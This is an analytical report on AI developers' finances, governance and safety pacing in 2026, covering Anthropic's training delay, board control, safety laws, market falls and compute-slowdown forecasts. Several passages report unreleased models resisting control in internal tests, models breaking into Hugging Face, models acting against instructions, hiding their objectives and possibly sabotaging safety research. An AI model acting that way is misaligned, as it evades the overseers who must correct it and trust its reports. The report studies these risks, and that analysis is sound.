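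Anthropic's shares had fallen below their issue price of $83 the week before the announcement, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after it, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). That added more than $100 billion to the company's value. This suggests that a developer can announce a modest delay without frightening its shareholders, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have liked the announcement because they expected the delay to change little. Anthropic also had plenty of cash by then, so its decision doesn't show how it would behave if it were short of money.

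### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates how long those capabilities are postponed. The estimate is low because Anthropic delays only one training run. Its researchers can continue their experiments in December, and the run that starts in January can use what they discover.

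Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even though the delay postpones dangerous AI by only a few days. Six weeks is a large part of a three-month commercial lead, so Anthropic may give up real revenue. The safety benefit depends mainly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If it makes the model much harder to steal, the delay could still be worth a lot.

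The 14-day wait could matter more if it became permanent. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

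Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, less than a quarter of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude separated us from the most dangerous systems, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. However, a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind rivals that didn't wait, and antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down together.

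Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. That description fits Anthropic's conduct in 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause and then paused twice for periods it chose itself.

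### Keeping models for internal use

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

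OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes the employees' account. The sources are anonymous and may be more worried than their colleagues, so we can't tell from the report how common their view is. Their account is more credible because the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased.

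One proposal under debate is for developers to stop releasing their most capable models and use them only internally. If a new model would bring in $500 million a month more than the old one, keeping it internal for a year would cost the developer $6 billion in sales, while its compute commitments stayed the same. The developer would save the compute needed to serve the new model, but its older models would gradually lose customers to rivals. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 depends on tripling its revenue, which would be very hard to do with only the models it already sells.

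Using a model only internally removes one large danger, which is misuse by criminals who would otherwise have access to it. But someone could still steal the model. It could also act against its instructions, as OpenAI's models did, and fewer people would be watching it than would watch a public product. A developer would probably use its best model to build the next one, so a misaligned model could pass on its faults or sabotage safety research. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

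Financial pressure could increase those risks. A developer that earns nothing from its best model has a strong reason to recover the cost by using the model to speed up research, the use that Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow. If the research succeeded, the company would have an even more capable model that it could not safely sell, and larger bills.

Developers could also sell the results of a model's work without giving customers access to the model. Mills mentions products for business, science and mathematics as possibilities. A drug company, for example, might pay for a list of promising molecules without ever using the model. This would earn some revenue and keep the model away from most criminals, but the developer would still have to control it while it worked.

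## Ownership and laws that can limit financial pressure

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic chose the delays of 2026 themselves, and the delays were short. A longer delay could set a company's leaders against its investors, and it would then matter who can overrule whom. Both companies keep most voting power away from investors. This protects a board that wants to be careful, but it doesn't require the board to be careful, and the company still has to pay its bills.

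### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. No rule specifies which of these should take priority. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Public benefit corporation status protects directors from angry investors if they put AI safety ahead of shareholder value, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains. But it also protects directors who do the opposite. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a board for failing to balance their interests with the company's public purpose, so a member of the public harmed by a model can't. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is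 less. At Anthropic's issue price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Even if shareholders meet this threshold, a court will accept almost any decision that informed directors made without a conflict of interest.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work through the directors they appoint. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, therefore overstates the trust's power when it says the trust can stop company decisions. The trustees do get advance notice of some major actions,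 such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Any four of them can decide how to use it, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. Anthropic can raise money by selling more stock without weakening the founders' control. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep control.

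The founders still have a personal financial interest, however. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the issue price. If they keep their pledges to give away 80%, each will still have about $4 billion.

The trust's majority is also less secure than its four seats suggest. For one of those seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of director, or its decision to remove one without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. If employees sided with the founders, the trust would have three directors of its own choosing, the founders would have three, and the director in the disputed seat would decide close votes. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

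Each part of the structure can change:

- The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.
- The trust's share has no expiry date. Before the listing, Anthropic could convert it into an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed.
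- When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it also described a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### Who controls OpenAI

A non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI's business since the company began seeking profits. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation. The foundation received about 26% of it, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. If the company sells new shares, the foundation's percentage falls, but it keeps this power.

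OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring, and it made promises to get their agreement. On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. As written, these promises are stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance interests, and both states can try to enforce them.

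However, the people who apply OpenAI's rules are less independent than Anthropic's trustees. At the time of the restructuring, every director of the foundation except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's share price, whereas Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when Anthropic becomes more valuable.

### If a board withheld a model for a year

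Suppose a board withholds a finished model for a year, and the model would have brought in an extra $2 billion a month. The delay would cost the company $24 billion in sales. Four of Anthropic's seven directors could make this decision, as could OpenAI's board or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, but many other people could make it hard to sustain.

**Shareholders** couldn't outvote the board at either company, but they could sell their shares or refuse to buy more. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Investors can also influence governance without votes by attaching conditions to their funding. In 2025 a funding round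 led by SoftBank would have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

**Lenders** could refuse further credit or demand changes if lost sales caused the company to break a loan condition.

**Cloud suppliers** get paid whether or not the company releases the model, so they would have little reason to object to the company holding it back until they doubted that it could pay them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion, which the company owes no matter who controls its votes. Some suppliers have other kinds of influence. SpaceX can end its contract with Anthropic at 90 days' notice and also develops rival models. Google supplies computing power, owns non-voting shares, resells Claude and competes with it.

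**Employees** could leave, and those who own stock lose money when a delay lowers its value. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman, saying he was not "consistently candid". Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion was in doubt. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the causes of the dispute are still contested, so it is not a clear example of safety conflicting with profit. But it shows that a board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the decision last. Employees could also support a delay, since many at both companies already worry about releasing their strongest models.

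Customers have no say in the decision, but many can switch to a rival within days. The $24 billion estimate would be too low if the company also lost sales of its existing models.

Whether the board could sustain the delay would depend largely on the company's reserves. Anthropic can draw on roughly $250 billion, so it could absorb the loss. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. Losing $24 billion of sales would raise that to as much as $64 billion and leave about $36 billion of its $100 billion in reserves, before any savings on the compute it would have used to serve the model. At the spending rate its forecasts imply for 2028, OpenAI would run out of cash in the middle of that year instead of near the end. Its board would have to start asking investors for money during the delay or soon after it, and those investors would want to know when the model would be released.

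### What Anthropic tells investors about danger

Anthropic warns investors that some people, including its own staff, fear that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says its models might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement. It also admits that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have bypassed them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

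Some of these warnings directly concern safety testing. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Limited liability would then leave most of the cost with the victims.

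Warnings like these do not commit a company to anything. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves, because investors who were warned of a danger will find it harder to sue over it. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic counts harms only where they might cost the company money. He proposes a separate statement of the risks to everyone else, and criticises Anthropic's reports on its public benefit for describing effort rather than results.

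Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He takes its prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A month later, Anthropic acted slightly more cautiously than its prospectus suggested by delaying a training run by six weeks on its own. But it also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development, so it has a commercial reason to keep any delay short.

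Anthropic has accepted a large commercial risk on principle at least once, when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The courts have since disagreed about that label. Anthropic says the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. But the company had just raised $30 billion, so the refusal doesn't show what it would do if it badly needed the contract.

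The critics are right that nothing in Anthropic's structure obliges it to withhold a dangerous model. Whether it would withhold one depends on who the directors and trustees are. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, a former head of the US central bank, a national security expert and a physicist. Outsiders also need to see the rules that bind the trustees. Three weeks before the prospectus came out, loops pointed out that the trust agreement was still secret and urged Anthropic to publish it.

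### What the law requires of every developer

Laws can set a minimum that a company must meet even when it is short of money. Three cover the most capable models:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
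| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

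The EU requires developers to test for and reduce serious risks from general-purpose models above a certain level of capability. The law presumes that a model has reached this level if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but left these duties in place. The European Commission can fine a developer, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Restriction or withdrawal should worry a developer more than a fine, since the largest fine based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, less than four days of the company's sales at their recent rate.

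California's law makes a developer's voluntary safety framework binding, but a developer that wants to drop a test can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law's fuller duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so OpenAI's heavy losses don't exempt it. But the maximum fine is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in as revenue in about 13 minutes.

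None of these laws sets a minimum testing time or requires developers to devote a set share of their compute to safety, so a company short of money could comply with all three and still test less than it used to. The New York legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version, which largely follows California's law, dropped that ban. State laws may also be vulnerable, since in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules in court.

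### Why developers can't easily agree to slow down together

In Gan's model, developers would accept much longer delays if all slowed down together. But US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to withhold better products looks much like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply.

Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry couldn't exempt itself from that decision.

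On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement. Public statements and similar behaviour are not usually enough to prove this, since each company may have reached the same view on its own.

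Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. If a court found that a joint slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $1.8 billion. A developer could owe much more for agreeing with its rivals to slow down for safety than for breaking California's safety law.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. This is true of much safety work, since a company can delay its own models or publish its test results without an agreement. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let developers share warnings about dangerous behaviour,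 but it would probably not protect an agreement to stop releasing models for six months, because that would directly reduce what customers could buy.

Developers can legally lobby together for a law that slows them all down, and they can obey such a law without breaking antitrust rules. The compulsory waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants would therefore avoid antitrust problems if Congress passed it.

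## How investors withdraw and what developers cut first

Founders who hold a majority of the votes can ignore unhappy shareholders, but they can't make anyone invest more. In autumn 2026, investors sold shares across the AI industry, and lenders demanded much higher interest from its weaker companies. By early December, companies that build data centres with borrowed money had suffered most, while the largest technology companies still planned to spend more.

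### How the money reaches a developer

Investors fund AI developers directly by buying their shares. Investors and lenders also fund the hyperscalers and neoclouds, which buy chips, install them in data centres and rent them to developers. Developers pay the rent with money from sales and from investors.

Some of the money invested in AI returns to the investor as sales. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has invested in its own customers and backed their data-centre loans. If Nvidia puts $2 billion into a neocloud that spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia records $2 billion of sales although no outsider has paid for any computing. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make real demand hard to gauge.

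### Why neoclouds lose funding first

Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion for a data centre that earns $1.2 billion a year before interest. At 7% interest, it pays $700 million and keeps $500 million. At 15%, it pays $1.5 billion and loses $300 million, even though its customers pay the same rent. A hyperscaler could build the same data centre with profits from online shopping or office software, so higher interest rates would hurt it much less.

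CoreWeave pays about 7% interest on 96% of its debt, mostly because its signed customers have top credit ratings, according to Rike and Buchanan's *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (2026). But by early November, buyers of its ordinary bonds, which fund the next data centres, wanted 15% to 16%.

CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September. Its revenue rose 168% in the third quarter, to $3.66 billion, but its interest bill of $846 million was four times its operating income, as Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. It planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, against revenue of about $13 billion, so it can't keep building without outside funding.

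CoreWeave's finance chief said that at current yields the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt (debt without specific assets behind it) through 2027. Instead, it was arranging a loan tied to customer contracts, at 7% to 7.5%, and expected $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Prepayments shift part of the cash shortage to developers, who need their own cash sooner if they have to pay in advance.

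Oracle shows that size alone does not protect a company. *On the Money* (Baker, 2026) describes it as the only hyperscaler without a hugely profitable business outside AI. Its shares fell 11.2% in the week of the US midterm elections, and its longest-dated bond yielded more than 8.7%, a rate typical of risky borrowers.

The other hyperscalers are also becoming more dependent on investors. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In one week in October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares (Ma, 2026, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*). The European Central Bank also counts more than $4 trillion of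 AI commitments that don't appear on big technology companies' balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

### The share falls of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell by about 12%, their largest one-day fall ever, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

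On 3 November, voters backed many candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres. Two days later, the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). During that day, Nvidia was down 9% and CoreWeave 12%, but Amazon was down only 2.5% and Alphabet 2% (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026).

Shares fell again later in the month. Shares in Nebius, another neocloud, fell 31% in the three days after its quarterly results. The company plans to spend more than $3 for every $1 of revenue in 2027, according to *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue* (Phillips, 2026). The Nasdaq lost 10% in the week to 20 November, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. Nvidia reported that week that its quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, but its shares fell 23%.

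The price of credit default swaps on CoreWeave's debt, which pay out if the company fails to repay, also jumped. Five-year cover reached a record price on 5 November. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reports that by 25 November the price had reached another record of 13.14% a year, so insuring $10 million of debt cost about $1.3 million a year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, this price implies roughly a two-in-three chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the swaps also charge for taking the risk.

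### What caused the falls

**Opposition to data centres** is the clearest cause of the falls on 5 November. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the US was expected to add in 2028. Losing that capacity would reduce the total by a smaller percentage. For example, if the country started 2028 with 100 units of capacity and planned to add 30, it would end the year with 121 instead of 130, or 7% less.

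But most of CoreWeave's fall came before the election. Its shares at least halved between 6 October and 5 November, and *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that they fell about 18% in the two days after the vote. A share that fell from $100 to $50 over the whole period would have been worth about $61 just before the vote. Some investors may have anticipated the result, but that can't easily explain such a large earlier loss.

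Doubts about returns hurt the hyperscalers in late October. Christopher Low, an economist at FHN Financial, said the returns on Alphabet's AI investments were "not very good" (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*). Investors also feared that AI was drawing users away from Google's search adverts, so some of the selling reflected AI's success.

Financing best explains why neoclouds fell furthest. US interest rates rose late in the summer, and Parekh reports that AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. Monthly figures vary a lot, though, and Microsoft's October bond sale alone was larger than September's total.

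Investors also began to fear that Nvidia would stop supporting neoclouds. In Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), Christopher Wood, a strategist at the bank Jefferies, said this fear helped drive the selling, and Nvidia said it would be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

The hyperscalers' shares recovered quickly after the election. By the end of that week Amazon was up 7.9%, while CoreWeave was down 15.4%. Investors who had lost faith in AI itself would probably have sold Amazon too. Baker suggests that local opposition might even help hyperscalers by keeping them from building unprofitable data centres, though this is speculative.

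Investors did sell shares in the hyperscalers later in November, but the causes of those sales are harder to separate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal on 17 November and returned on 23 November, when Nvidia's shares rose by 30%. Amazon still fell by 3% and Oracle by 5% on 25 November, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*.

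### Whether spending has fallen

The four largest spenders' capital expenditure exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The table shows their spending and how their plans for the year changed.

| | Spent in third quarter | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
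| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Microsoft says its spending will accelerate. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them.

In July, Microsoft planned to spend $175 billion in 2026, but it later cut that figure. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft blamed the cut on late deliveries of capacity from other companies, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. However, Microsoft also cancelled a deal to rent computing power from Oracle and pulled out of a British data-centre project, officially because of the project's power supply. Baker takes these decisions as signs of a wider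 retreat. Microsoft may instead have become choosier about suppliers, since it was also tightening its oversight of some neocloud projects.

The hyperscalers announced these plans before the election and will probably not update them until their next results in early 2027. Nvidia's revenue also lags, because customers order chips months in advance. Better evidence comes from the memory-chip maker Micron, which said in late November that it had sold 75% of what it can make in 2027.

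Forecasters have lowered their expectations mainly for the weaker companies. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital expenditure for 2027–2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. It still expects neoclouds' spending to grow by about 40% in 2027, then by less than 10% in 2028. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, now expects growth in the industry's capital expenditure to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029.

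Lenders have begun to pull back from neoclouds, but spending has not started to fall. Even CoreWeave raised its 2026 spending forecast in November, and the trading firm Jane Street has since agreed to invest another $3 billion in it, CFi.CN reports. A slowdown would probably appear first in neocloud projects due to open in 2028.

### What a developer can cut quickly

Investors' change in mood has started to affect developers. OpenAI was still struggling to close its funding round in early December, and shares in SoftBank, one of its main backers, fell by 14.5% on 20 November. A developer that couldn't raise enough money would have to cut spending, and some costs are much easier to cut than others.

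| Cost | How soon it can fall | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Days, through lower message limits | The developer shows fewer adverts and wins fewer subscribers |
| Training runs and experiments | Days or weeks | The developer still pays for chips it has contracted to rent |
| Short-notice compute | Weeks or months, as rentals end | Paying customers may need it |
| Staff | Months | Redundancy costs money, and pay in shares uses no cash |
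| Signed compute contracts | Often years | The supplier has to agree to a change |

Research is the obvious place to cut, since it accounted for almost all of OpenAI's operating loss in 2025, but stopping a training run saves little cash if the developer has already committed to paying for the chips. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, including $6 billion on research, and can cancel only $3 billion of the total. Stopping all research would save $3 billion, and the developer would still have to pay $3 billion for chips its researchers no longer used.

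The developer's options for those chips depend on why money was short. If only investors had left, it could use the chips to serve more customers and raise its revenue within weeks. Anthropic bought expensive short-notice compute in the third quarter, so it would probably have found a use for the chips. If customers were leaving too, the chips would sit idle or the developer would have to sublet them at a loss.

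Training is easier to cut than a data centre built to serve customers. A training run lasts months, and the developer can choose not to start another, while a data centre needs years of paying customers to recover its cost. In a downturn, most of the loss could therefore fall on the companies that own data centres, and developers could rent the unused chips cheaply. Wood similarly expects compute to get cheaper for everyone else if the most speculative demand disappears.

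This argument works for a developer whose contracts are about to end, but much less well for one that has promised to pay today's prices for a decade. Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by its listing. About half falls due within five years, an average of about $90 billion a year, which is well above its present revenue. A newcomer without such contracts would gain much more from a fall in prices.

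### Whether safety teams would be cut early

Cutting safety teams would not save enough to rescue a developer. If safety took 5% of a $50 billion budget, closing every safety team would save at most $2.5 billion.

Managers under financial pressure often cut every department, and safety research is hard to defend because it brings in little revenue. Its compute is especially easy to cut, because a manager can reassign a team's chips to serve paying customers without laying anyone off or announcing anything. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the compute it had been promised, even while investors were eager to fund the company.

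A developer short of cash would probably keep the tests and misuse filters it needs to sell its models, because European law requires testing and a scandal could drive away business customers. It doesn't need research on controlling future models to make those sales, and the benefits of that research may be years away. This research would probably lose compute early, along with long-term research on making models more capable. No frontier developer has yet gone through a severe cash shortage, so this order is a prediction based on developers' incentives.

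## How far less investment would slow AI capability

If investors forced developers to spend less, AI progress would slow only to the extent that it depends on compute. Better training methods also make models more capable, and AI now helps researchers find them. A downturn could therefore delay dangerous abilities by years or by a few months, depending mainly on whether developers can keep improving their methods without a growing supply of chips.

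### From compute to time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct estimate. It measures capability by time horizon, defined as the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that developers used for research and training grew at a steady rate.

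Their model has two parts. The first makes time horizon (Y) depend on training compute (C) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms (A):

Y = F(A × C)

An algorithm that gets the same result from half the compute doubles A. The second part covers how algorithms improve. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute too:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

E is the compute used for experiments and k is a constant. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the algorithms improve.

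If E grows steadily, the algorithms soon settle into steady growth as well. For the right-hand side to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. Writing g(A) for the growth rate of A, that means

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Now suppose that 1% more effective compute (A × C) makes the time horizon γ% longer. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the two growth rates, so

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + (λ/β) × g(E)]

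If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, both grow at the same rate g, and the equation becomes

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

If γ is constant, so is everything that multiplies g. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizon, so time horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and λ/β at about 0.95, so time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute quadruples every year, its continuous growth rate is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), so time horizon grows at a rate of 1.23 and doubles every 6.8 months. If compute only doubles every year, both rates halve and time horizon doubles every 13.6 months. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month requires about 4.4 doublings, which would take about two and a half years at the faster rate and five at the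 slower one.

### The seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate as before and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly after that.

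A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A model that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown starts. If the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen, a milestone that is four doublings away arrives 28 months late, and one that is eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. The 80% milestone is further away because a model's time horizon is always shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%.

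In this scenario, OpenAI's spending keeps rising, only less steeply. If investors panicked and spending fell, the delays would be longer. However, the forecast is out of date, since OpenAI told investors in July 2026 that it expected to spend $856 billion on compute over five years. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. It is better evidence that the timing of distant milestones is very sensitive to compute growth than that any of them will arrive in a particular year.

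### How well the evidence supports the model

To test the first part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two freely available families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after adjusting for models with too little training data for their size.

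Whitfill and colleagues accept that thirty data points from two families are thin evidence. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models. If that levelling-off is real, a slowdown would delay milestones for longer, because the last steps to each one need even more compute. The delay to week-long tasks at 50% reliability would rise from two years to seven.

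This comparison can't test the model's second and more important assumption, that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. The same paper estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, although its data are consistent with anything from 2-fold to 37-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold. Algorithms therefore contribute roughly half of the growth in effective compute. If they kept improving at that rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would raise the doubling time from seven months to about nine, rather than to the fourteen expected under the model.

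Human researchers could make progress slightly less dependent on compute. In a version of the model that includes their labour, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. AI could reduce the slowdown much more if it worked as a researcher. On the same figures, if compute had been quadrupling every year before its growth halved, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold each year to prevent any slowdown. No company could hire that fast, so almost all of the added labour would have to come from AI.

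### Whether AI is already speeding up its own research

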